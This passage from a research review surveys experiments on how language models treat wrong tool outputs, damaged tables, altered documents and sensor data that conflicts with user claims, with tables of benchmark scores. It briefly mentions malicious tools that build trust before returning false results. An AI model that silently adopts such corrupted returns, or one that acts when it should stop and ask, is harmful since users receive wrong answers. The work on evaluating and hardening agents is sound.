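| A | 4 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| B | 3 | 6.00 | 9999 |
| C | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| D | | 7.00 | 9999 |

Suppose the model knows for certain that both 9999s are wrong. Orders A and C suggest that a total is the number of units times the price, so the total for B should be $18.00. The number of units for D is missing and can't be worked out from the table. The best treatment is to correct B and leave out D, which gives an average of $16.00. Leaving out both gives $15.00, and counting both as zero gives $7.50. The same mark on the same value therefore calls for different treatment in the two rows, and the mark doesn't show which treatment each row needs.

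Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters on all 154 reviewed items. The models answered each question from the damaged table, a version with every critical cell marked as wrong, and a version that people had already repaired. For the marked version, the prompt told the model to treat the marks as facts, correct a value where the table supported a correction, and otherwise exclude the row. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

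| Model | Damaged, with code | Marked, with code | Repaired, with code | Repaired, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 | 29.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 | 37.0 |

With code, the marks raised accuracy by 8.4 to 11.0 points, which could be due to chance. Repairing the table instead of marking it added another 39.0 to 59.1 points. The models were nearly perfect on repaired tables, so calculation can't have been what held them back. Without code, calculation was clearly an obstacle too, since Qwen Plus got only 29.2% right even when the table contained no relevant errors.

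The gap may overstate how bad the models are at choosing a repair. The researchers marked a cell by wrapping its value in a label, which put text that a program can't add up into a column of numbers. A model could choose the right treatment and still write code that failed on the label. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who builds a checker that flags suspicious values for an agent, because the agent will often be told where the problem is and still give the wrong number.

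### Inspecting shuffled copies

If a model overlooks faults because of where they are in a table, it may catch more of them by looking at the table in several orders. Zhang and colleagues built a workflow on this idea, in which the model inspects five shuffled copies of the table separately and a program combines its lists of suspect rows. The model then gets the original table, the combined list and detailed instructions on when to correct a value, when to drop a row and when to leave the data alone. It applies its repairs to a working copy and answers the question with code.

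On 313 items, the workflow raised accuracy over an ordinary code agent by 18.5 points for MiniMax-M2.5, 10.9 for Qwen Plus, 8.3 for GLM-4.5-Air, 8.0 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 3.8 for GPT-5 Mini. The gain for GPT-5 Mini could be due to chance. MiniMax's gain exaggerates the workflow's benefit because the model did badly with code. It scored 32.6% with code, 44.4% by reading the table directly and 51.1% with the workflow.

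Results for Qwen Plus show where the improvement came from. The ordinary code agent scored 54.0%, and adding the instructions without a list of suspect rows raised this to 57.5%. The score rose to 60.7% with five inspections of the table in its original order and to 64.9% with five inspections of shuffled copies. Shuffling clearly helped the model find faults, raising the complete discovery rate from 58.9% to 78.7%, but its effect on the final answers is less certain. Even when the list contained every critical row, the model got 39 of 111 answers wrong.

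The workflow requires five extra calls, each of which reads the whole table, plus a turn for the repairs. The lists also contain false alarms. Qwen Plus flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 reviewed items that had no critical rows. The instructions leave it to the model to dismiss false alarms. They also contain rules for particular kinds of fault, including blanks, placeholder values and mixed formats, which are among the faults that RADAR puts into its tables, so the workflow could well help less on data with other problems.

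### Columns that slip out of line

Tables that come from scanned pages, PDFs or websites often have layout faults too. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested nine kinds of distortion on tables from WikiTQ. Four affect the content: look-alike characters (S for 5), stray characters, swapped decimal and thousands separators, and labels that don't fit their values. The other five affect the structure: columns that slip down relative to their neighbours, rows that slip sideways, merged entries, split entries, and footnote marks inside cells. A model and then human annotators filtered the results, keeping 506 items in which the distortion affected how to work out the answer but the answer could still be recovered.

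Given the table as text and access to code, GPT-5.4 fell from 84.0% on the original tables to 65.0% on the distorted ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 78.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 53.7% to 22.0%. The scores are from May 2026, and the faults were chosen because they matter, so the results don't show how often a model would fail on ordinary data. Dutta and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat a table as well formed, and either miss a distortion or discard affected entries they could have repaired.

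With text and code, Opus got every answer right when rows slipped sideways, but only 52.5% when columns slipped down. GPT-5.4 got 36.1% when columns slipped down. A sideways slip puts a name in a column of numbers, which is easy to notice. After a downward slip, the column still contains plausible values of the right type, but they belong to different records. A person might spot the gap at the top of the column, but an image of the table didn't help Opus. Without code, it scored 37.7% on these items whether it got text or an image.

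The researchers also tried warning the models in the prompt that the table might be distorted and telling them how to handle it. With text and code, this raised GPT-5.4 to 74.1% and Opus to 84.5%, not far below Opus's score on the original tables. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained less than a point. The warning helped more with faulty content than with faulty structure, and slipped columns remained the hardest kind of distortion for both GPT-5.4 and Opus. The best score on slipped columns was 70.5%, which Opus reached when it had the warning and could open the table file only with code.

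Training was less successful. Dutta and colleagues trained two small models on a mixture of original and distorted tables, with worked examples of checking and repair. Gemma-3-4B improved from 30.4% to 39.1% on distorted tables, but from 32.6% to 55.9% on the original ones. It seems to have improved more at answering questions about tables in general than at repairing distorted ones.

The case for the warning is stronger, but the study doesn't show whether a model that expects distortions starts to "repair" correct tables. It gives only one score for each model on the original tables, and compares the results both with and without the warning to that score. The risk is real, since the instruction that Yang and colleagues added to make models more sceptical of web searches also lowered accuracy when the search results were right.

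## Experiments in which the tool returns a wrong number

A model could detect the bad values in the damaged tables by looking at the rest of the table, but a calculator usually returns only one number. To catch an error, the model has to do some of the work itself, such as estimating how large the answer should be, checking the sign or last digit, or redoing the calculation. Researchers test whether models do any of this by changing a tool's correct result before the model sees it.

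### The broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, tested how models handle wrong output from a calculator. They generated 300 calculations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The prompt contained the calculation, the calculator's output and an instruction to refer to that output. In the broken version, they replaced a digit (25 became 21), added or removed digits (25 became 205) or flipped the sign (25 became -25). They call these errors silent because they come with no error message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

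| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-3.5 could do most of these calculations without a calculator, yet it usually copied the wrong output, sometimes with an invented justification. The comparison is a little unfair because the scores without a calculator come from each model's best of three prompts, which asked all five models for step-by-step reasoning and gave four of them worked examples. When the researchers added both to the broken-calculator prompt, GPT-3.5 got 87% right, about the same as without a calculator, but Command-R still got only 11%. A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to check its output, also helped some models.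 On its own, this addition raised Command-R+ from 57% to 76%.

The models were better at spotting a wrong output than at replacing it. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly, and GPT-4 judged 92% correctly. The larger models rejected most of the wrong outputs even on calculations they couldn't do themselves.

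Rejections correlated much more closely with the number of changed characters than with the size of the error. Replacing 123 with 119 changes two characters and shifts the value by 4, while replacing it with -123 changes one character and shifts the value by 246. All five models also rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million. Together, these results are worrying for an agent that handles raw coin balances, where one extra zero multiplies the holding by ten.

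All these models are now obsolete. The design also had two problems that later experiments fixed. The models never called the calculator, because its output was already in the prompt, and the scores are averages, so they don't show whether a model got calculations wrong that it could do correctly alone.

### A code executor that rescales its results

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues gave 14 models a code executor and 300 problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The models had to round each answer to three decimal places. The executor ran the code each model wrote, but the researchers then multiplied every number in the output by a factor that stayed the same throughout the problem.

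The factor depends on a percentage *p*. If *o* is the true output and *r* = 1 + *p*/100, the model receives

*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r*, or *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*,

where *s* is either +1 or -1. Say the true output is 250 and *p* is 20, so *r* is 1.2. The model then receives 300 if the researchers multiply and keep the sign, or -208.33 if they divide and flip it. The other two possibilities are 208.33 and -300, and each of the four kinds occurs in a quarter of the problems.

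Mild errors have a *p* between 1 and 100, and gross errors have a *p* between 101 and 10,000. The researchers drew small values of *p* more often than large ones. Half of the mild errors have a *p* of 10 or less, which would turn 250 into 275 at most. Half of the gross errors change the result by a factor of about 11 or more.

Running the same code again doesn't expose the error, because the factor is the same each time. But a model could catch it by using the same faulty tool to work backwards. Suppose the executor returns 300 for 12.5 × 20. If the model then uses it to divide 300 by 20, the executor returns 18 instead of the true quotient, 15, and neither matches the original 12.5.

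The table gives the results as percentages. The override rate is the adoption rate on problems that the model solved in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Model | Right without the tool | Mild errors adopted | Mild errors with the right sign adopted | Gross errors adopted | Override rate, mild errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
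| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91.1 | 19.2 | 36.2 | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4 | 20.4 | 40.9 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.0 | 21.0 | 40.7 | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.3 | 23.8 | 46.2 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8 | 37.9 | 66.4 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 87.6 | 39.4 | 65.1 | 30.9 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 73.1 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 75.1 | 40.1 | 49.1 |
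| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 52.2 | 88.2 | 26.8 | 52.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2 | 54.6 | 76.9 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | 58.0 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 77.1 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
| Average | 85.3 | 35.5 | 56.3 | 24.5 | 33.5 |

A model that can do the arithmetic itself can still adopt a tool's wrong answer. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B both solved about 93% of the problems alone, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted twelve times as many mild errors as Muse-Glimmer-30B, and more than half of the gross ones. Size made little difference within the Gemma and GPT-OSS families. The reasoning versions of both Qwen models adopted fewer mild errors than the ordinary versions, but the smaller model's reasoning version did not adopt fewer gross errors.

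The averages understate how often models adopt believable errors, because half of the mild errors also have the wrong sign. Models adopted 56.3% of mild errors with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Even on problems they could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of mild errors with the right sign. An ordinary fault, such as a stale exchange rate, would make a figure too high or too low without changing its sign, so the adoption rates for errors with the right sign are probably closer to what would happen in practice.

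### Which results the models questioned

The kind of calculation mattered almost as much as the sign. Models adopted mild errors in 13.0% of additions and 15.8% of remainders, compared with 36.6% of divisions, 42.7% of multiplications, 48.0% of powers and 57.1% of logarithms. A model can do an addition almost immediately, but it needs several steps to work out a logarithm and may never take them once the executor has returned a result.

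Some models may have checked only the sign of the powers the tool returned. All the bases were positive, so any negative result had to be wrong. Seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of the corrupted powers, which is roughly what would happen if they rejected every negative result and accepted every positive one, whatever its size.

Some models didn't make even that check on logarithms. One problem was to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05. The answer can't be negative, because 2.5 raised to a negative power is less than 1. Half of the corrupted logarithms had the wrong sign, yet GPT-OSS-120B adopted all of them and GPT-5.4-mini adopted 98.7%.

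The prompt told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, and this instruction may have raised the adoption rates. Runs in which a model never called the tool count as runs without adoption, which lowers the rates. GPT-OSS-20B skipped the tool fairly often, receiving no return in 52 of 300 runs in a separate collection with correct outputs, so its adoption rate per wrong return is probably higher than the table suggests.

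Models adopted wrong numbers less often in word problems. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 871 school-style problems with awkwardly large numbers, using mild errors that always kept the right sign. On average, the models adopted the wrong number 21.5% of the time, ranging from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These problems need only elementary arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference. A story about apples or wages also gives more clues to what a sensible answer looks like than a bare logarithm does.

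### The same wrong number from a user

Models adopted wrong numbers far more often when the numbers came from the executor than when they came from the user or the context. The researchers gave six of the models the same mildly wrong outputs in two other ways, either stated by the user in the message or with the same statement under the heading "Context". The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the executor, 1.8% from the user and 3.8% from the context. On problems they could solve alone, the rates were 39.4%, 0.2% and 1.5%.

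The six models solved about 86% of the problems with no help and about 97% when the user supplied the correct result, which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring the user. They evidently used the user's correct numbers and rejected the wrong ones, which they failed to do with the executor.

With web search, the same six models adopted 75.4% of wrong answers from the tool, 77.4% from the user and 82.7% from the context, so the arithmetic result doesn't mean that models trust tools more than people. The conditions in the arithmetic test also differed in more than the source of the number. A model with an executor had been told to use it, had written the code, and received the wrong number as that code's output. A model without an executor had little choice but to do the calculation itself, and could then compare its answer with the user's. A likely explanation is that having a tool stops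 the model from doing the calculation that would expose the error.

If so, experiments that put a wrong tool output straight into the prompt, such as the broken calculator experiment, may badly underestimate how often a working agent accepts one. A developer who wants to know how an agent treats a faulty executor needs to let the agent call it.

### Wrong facts and chains of tools

The other two tools in the study return text, though some of the wrong answers were numbers. One is web search, and the researchers edited its results for 418 factual questions. Models adopted 68.0% of plausible wrong answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and the override rate for these answers was 56.4%. They adopted 36.9% of made-up answers, which included invented names and absurd figures, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971. They also adopted 12.6% of unrelated answers,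 such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

The third tool was another language model, which summarised documents. When the researchers replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one, models passed on the false claim in 40.1% of cases and overrode it in 26.8%. They passed it on in 24.0% of cases for well-known papers and 55.4% for papers published after their training data ended. We would expect this pattern if models resist errors mainly where they have a strong prior.

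To imitate real tasks, which often need both a fact and a calculation, the researchers wrote 54 problems in which six models had to find a literary fact, convert it into a number with a supplied table, and apply one operation. When the tools returned correct results, the models got over 98% right. When the researchers corrupted both returns, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a summary and 19.8% if it came from a search. The models adopted about half or more of the wrong returns from each tool.

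Errors in a chain can also partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose the task is to multiply a value by 3, and the right fact leads to the value 50. The first tool returns a wrong fact that leads to 40, and the executor then returns a product that is 20% too high. The agent reports 144 instead of 150. Both tools were wrong, but the answer looks plausible to anyone who knows roughly what the total should be.

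The experiments with stronger models cover only web search. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4 adopted 52.0% of plausible wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 5 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2% and Grok 4.6 48.9%. Their override rates, based on a single attempt with the tool and one without, were between 33.3% and 40.0%. These rates don't show how the models would handle wrong results from the code executor, because a model can do badly with one tool and well with the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of plausible wrong search answers but only 8.3% of mildly wrong calculations.

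### A wrong return compared with none

Adoption rates measure how often an agent uses a wrong return, but not whether it would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) compares three versions of the same agent. They had the same prompt, available actions and number of steps, and differed only in whether the tool's returns were correct, misleading or uninformative.

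In a small trial, Qwen2.5-7B worked on 100 school mathematics problems. In one condition, the calculator was corrupted so that it shifted whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong result if the model repeated the calculation. The model got 52% right with no calculator results, 83% with the correct calculator and 14% with the corrupted one, so the corrupted calculator lowered its score by more (38 points) than the correct one raised it (31 points).

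The researchers found the same order with text. On questions that require facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. The last score probably exaggerates how readily GPT-4o believed what it read. The misleading pages were mostly off the subject and didn't suggest a particular wrong answer. The model also used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking.

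The damage also depended on whether the tool stayed broken. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 with no information and 44.8 with correct pages. A brief fault may therefore do little harm if the agent has a reason to query the tool again, but an agent that looks up one balance and acts on it won't see a later, correct result.

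### Deference to a graph neural network

The wrong returns so far were all artificial, but *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, June 2026) studied a tool that makes mistakes of its own. The tool was a graph neural network, a program that learns to predict something about an item partly from the items it is linked to. Here the items were scientific papers linked by citations, and the agent had to assign each paper to one of 40 subject classes. The agent could request a predicted class with a confidence score from the network, and a separate score for how likely the prediction was to be wrong.

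Wang and Vemuri sorted the papers into three groups by how many of their neighbours belonged to the same class. The network classified 30% of the papers correctly in the lowest group, 44% in the middle one and 71% in the highest. Qwen2.5-7B nevertheless gave the same class as the network for about 98% of papers. In 83% of cases it made only one call, so it got the prediction but not the warning score.

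Larger Qwen2.5 models deferred to the network more. Agreement rose from 60% for the version with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for the 3-billion version and 98% for the 7-billion one. The half-billion version could hardly call the tool, so the trend rests mainly on the difference between two small models, the 1.5-billion and 3-billion versions, and it may not hold for other families. Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%. As in the arithmetic test, the prompt included an instruction for the agent to consult its tools.

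The researchers call the agent a parrot and argue that its deference reduced its accuracy. They compared it with an ideal selector that knew, for each paper, whether the agent would be right with the network, with a list of the neighbours' known classes, or with no tool. This selector was 12 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter agent. In the group where most neighbours shared the paper's class, the gap was 12 points for the 3-billion version and 22 for the 7-billion one, because the bigger model was better at using the alternatives.

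Although the network was unreliable, copying it was close to the best policy these agents had. The agent with the network didn't have the list of neighbours, so its only alternative was its own judgment. Without tools, Qwen2.5-7B classified 16%, 20% and 42% of the papers correctly in the three groups, well below the network each time. Mistral and OLMo, which deferred less, were right for 32% and 36% of papers, while the network alone got 49%. When the researchers tried to use the available information to predict when the network would be wrong, they recovered at most a third of the gap.

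### When trusting the tool is reasonable

That result supports a general objection to experiments in which every return is wrong. Tools are usually right, so a model that trusts them is usually right too, but these experiments count that trust as a failure. Suppose an executor returns a wrong result once in 1,000 calls, and a model working alone gets 15% of the same problems wrong, which is about the average in the arithmetic test. If the two disagree, the odds are about 176 to 1 that the model made the mistake, so it should accept the executor's result.

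The comparison with no feedback leads to a similar conclusion. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B imply that a calculator helps overall as long as it is corrupted on fewer than about 45% of problems and correct on the rest. For GPT-4o and the misleading pages, the limit is about 21%, which is still a higher failure rate than most developers would accept.

The override rate is meant to answer this objection. It leaves out problems that a model couldn't have solved, so a high rate shows that the wrong return often replaced an answer the model could have reached itself. But during the run, the model isn't told that this is one of the problems it gets right, and the rate doesn't measure how often tools fail in practice. The rate can also include problems that a model got right by guessing. In one extension, Yang and colleagues asked seven models four-choice questions about long documents. The models got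 40.3% right without the tool, when guessing alone would give 25%, so the override rate of 91.9% there must include many lucky guesses. A model is very unlikely to guess an arithmetic answer to three decimal places, so the rates for the code executor are more trustworthy.

Still, the objection only partly excuses the models. The odds of 176 to 1 apply only if the number itself gives no evidence of whether it is right. A model that often gets the third decimal place wrong will rarely be wrong by a factor of 50, and it can rule out a negative power without calculating anything. The 24.5% adoption of gross errors is therefore harder to defend than the 56.3% adoption of mild errors with the right sign. Instead of choosing between the tool's number and its own, the model can also run a different calculation, or tell the user that the figures disagree, which the models in this study rarely did.

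A code executor almost never makes an arithmetic mistake, but it runs code that the model wrote, and that code can be wrong without crashing, as it often was in the JSON tests. It is therefore much safer to claim that the executor is reliable than that the number it returned answers the question.

A wrong return can also be deliberate. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face malicious tools. A tool's past record is poor evidence that it can be trusted when an attacker may have made it return correct results to gain the agent's trust.

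### When no correct number is available

In most of these experiments, the model could in principle find the right answer, but an agent often can't. Suppose a GPS record shows that someone walked 7 km in ten minutes. That is 42 km/h, so the distance, the time or the label is wrong, but nothing in the record shows which. An agent that has to log the walk or pay out a fitness reward should stop and ask.

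*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they shouldn't go ahead, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. An agent passes only if it completes the first task and declines or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Not all the changes are numerical. In one task, a file's own data lists its version as 2024, while the official register lists it as 2025.

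Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem. The 17 models passed 28% of these pairs on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40%. They did much better when a critical tool failed. GPT-5.5, for example, passed 76.1% of those pairs but only 30.0% of the pairs with conflicting evidence. This fits Sun and colleagues' argument that an agent has far less evidence of a problem when a tool silently returns an ordinary-looking wrong value than when it plainly doesn't work.

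Liu and colleagues found that in tasks where the problem came to light only while the agent was working, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence that should have stopped the agent. They also found that models were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only required a report.

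## Experiments in which correct data conflict with what the model expects or is told

Researchers have also given models correct data that contradict another source, such as the model's prior, a user's claim or the laws of physics the model learned in training. A model that follows the other source may be ignoring the data, but it may also have been unable to interpret the data, never collected the right data or made a mistake in its code. Most of these experiments can't fully separate these causes.

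### Documents with altered numbers

An early test, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), covered both conflicts in which the document was right and the model wrong, and the reverse. The researchers asked six models more than 1,200 questions, first without help and then with a document that contained an answer. Most of the answers were numbers, including drug doses, Olympic records, news figures and years. The researchers then altered the answers in the documents, multiplying doses, records and news figures by one of ten factors between 0.1 and 10 and moving years forward or back by up to a century.

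One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitated adults, which the source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg when given a document with the correct figure. It also answered 45 mg when the document had 45, but stayed with 20 mg when the document had 3, 12 or 300.

As in this example, models generally adopted a document's number less often the further it was from their own answer. For the three models with available token probabilities, the researchers also used those probabilities to measure the model's confidence in its own answer. When that confidence was 10 points higher, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

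The table covers cases in which exactly one of the two sources was right. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Document wrong: adopted it | Document right: used it | Document right: kept own wrong answer | Document right: gave a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
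| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 10.2 |

The models differed widely in how often they let a wrong document override a correct answer, but all of them rarely ignored a correct document. They rarely did so partly because the correct documents were tested on questions the model had got wrong without help, and models are often unsure of such answers. GPT-4o, for example, got only 8.8% of the news questions right without a document. An agent that is confident in an outdated coin price might ignore correct data more often.

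The prompt also told the models to use the document. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgment, it followed documents less often, and whether it followed them depended more on its confidence.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on the document by comparing a model's confidence in its answers with and without it. They ranked each confidence score against the model's usual confidence in that situation and kept the answer that ranked higher. With the two kinds of conflict weighted equally, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all conflicts in which GPT-4o wrongly adopted the document's answer fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. For Llama-3, the latter rose from 2.1% to 18.8%. On GPT-4o's figures, the method improves accuracy only if the document is wrong in roughly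 a quarter or more of the conflicts.

Adding four similar documents to the prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its own correct answer from 35.5% to 53.5%. It lowered the share in which Claude Opus used a correct document from 90.1% to 77.8%, mainly because Claude Opus more often gave a third answer that matched neither the document's nor its own. That drop looks more like misreading than a preference for its own answer.

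### Tool answers and remembered answers

*ClashEval* put its documents into the prompt, whereas Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied models that can call tools. They asked seven models the same questions twice, telling them to use only their memory the first time and only tools the second time. They counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came from five standard benchmarks and covered mathematics, science, health, the humanities and obscure facts. The table gives percentages of all questions.

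| Model | Answers conflict | Only the tool answer right | Only the memory answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

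The paper gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but these seven rates average 39.9%. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science and least common in the humanities and social sciences.

A conflict here means only that the model's answer from memory differs from its answer with a tool. The model could have received a correct result and rejected it on at most 1.2 to 9.1% of the questions. For the models with the most conflicts, the memory answer was right far more often than the tool answer. These models probably chose the wrong tool, called it with the wrong inputs or misread what it returned.

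Cheng and colleagues then showed each model its two answers and asked it to settle the conflict. They define memory bias as the probability that a model keeps its remembered answer when the tool's answer is right, and tool bias as the reverse. The scores they report can't be these probabilities, and they aren't good evidence of which source the models prefer. GPT-4o's scores, 41.9% for memory bias and 41.7% for tool bias, add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which its two answers agreed. The same is true of five of the other six models. GPT-4o's memory bias score therefore doesn't show that it discards a correct tool answer in about four out of ten such conflicts. Audits of reasoning traces are more informative, and they include cases in mathematics where a model ignored the correct output of its own code.

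Warning the models about misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and giving them additional retrieved information lowered it by 1.9 to 19.7 points. However, a lower conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

### Sensor readings against a user's claim

*Authority Inversion*, the May 2026 study in which models believed users over motion sensors, seems to be a much clearer case of ignored data. Zhang and colleagues built 252 conflicts from four datasets. Of these, 144 are from two datasets about recognising an activity, such as walking or sitting, 48 are about a smart home, and 60 are about health. The study's figure of 576 conflicts counts the 144 activity conflicts once for each of the four models that received them.

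The researchers generated the readings from known statistical patterns, sensor layouts and clinical ranges, so they knew the right answers. The model received a question, four options, the readings and a contradictory claim from the user, and had to respond immediately with one letter. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which each model chose the sensor's answer and the percentage in which it chose the user's. The remaining answers matched neither. The activity column covers the larger of the two activity datasets, and the smaller one gave almost the same results.

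| Model | Activity: sensor / user | Smart home: sensor / user | Health: sensor / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 / 100 | 10.4 / 89.6 | 55.0 / 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 / 90.0 | 10.4 / 83.3 | 5.0 / 11.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 / 100 | 8.3 / 91.7 | 25.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0 / 98.8 | 37.5 / 62.5 | 51.7 / 10.0 |

In activity recognition, the models sided with the user at least 90.0% of the time. The 88.8% in the study's summary seems to be the difference between Llama's two rates, 90.0% and 1.3%.

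The three kinds of data differ in how much interpretation they need. An activity reading lists 14 features in lines such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". No single feature shows that someone is walking, and the prompt gives no typical values for comparison. A smart-home log has times and room names. A health reading might give a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute next to the person's usual 65, so the change is clear from the reading itself.

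On the health questions, the user's claim lost most of its influence, but the models often didn't follow the readings either. Llama chose neither answer in 83.3% of cases and GLM in 75.0%. The datasets cover different subjects, so format may not explain the whole difference. To test format separately, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same sensor data in words. Llama's accuracy over all the conflicts rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at 15.1%, so format had a modest effect on at least one model.

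The researchers conclude that the models can't make use of the raw features. Sensible caution could also explain why the models believed the user, since real sensors drift and break, but the researchers reply that a cautious model would distrust readable health data as well, and these models didn't. The researchers' own check supports their conclusion. Two of the models received only the sensor data, with no user to contradict it, and answered 28.6 to 40.5% of the questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that can't tell walking from sitting in the data has good reason to accept what the user says. The outcome therefore fits the definition of ignored data, although the cause is closer to misreading.

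### Inside the four models

The researchers also examined what happens inside the models. Just before a model answers, its internal state is a vector with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. Adding sensor data or a user's claim to the prompt shifts this vector. Only a small part of the shift can affect which of the four letters wins, because the scores for four letters depend on at most four directions. The researchers therefore calculated a ratio:

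context integration ratio = size of the part of the shift that can affect the answer ÷ size of the whole shift

Both sizes exclude any change in the vector's length, which doesn't affect the answer. A random shift would score about 0.03 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. On activity recognition, the sensor data scored between 0.027 and 0.080, and the user's claim between 0.066 and 0.165. The sensor data evidently changed the models' internal states, but mostly in ways that didn't affect the choice.

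Zhang and colleagues describe the sensor scores as close to chance. That is accurate for Llama, but the other three models scored about 1.4 to 2.4 times what a random shift would give for their size.

A second index accounts for which answer each source favours. It runs from -1, where the user's claim dominates, to +1, where the sensor does, and averaged about -0.81 on activity recognition. The researchers suggest using it to check a system before deployment, but its sign can fail to match the source the model sides with more often. For Qwen3-35B on the smart-home questions, the index was 0.06, although the model sided with the user in 62.5% of cases.

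The researchers tested their account causally by taking 802 wrong decisions and pushing the model's internal state in the direction that separates the right answer from the user's. This reversed 80.2% of the decisions, while pushes of the same size in random directions reversed none. The result confirms that these directions control the choice, but it doesn't show that the model had extracted the right answer from the sensor data, because the researchers needed to know that answer to calculate the directions.

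In another intervention, the researchers removed the part of the internal state through which the user's claim affected the answer, without adding anything in favour of the sensor. Accuracy on activity recognition rose from 0–1.6% to 4.7–30.0%. If the models had understood the readings and merely deferred to the user, accuracy should have risen well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The proposed remedy has the same limitation. It blends the model's internal state with the state produced by the question and options alone. On activity recognition, this raised the accuracy of the two models tested to between 21.9 and 27.5%, about as good as guessing. That makes sense, since the blend weakens the influence of both the sensor data and the user's claim. When there was no conflicting claim, the blend lowered accuracy from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%.

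### A ready answer and raw features

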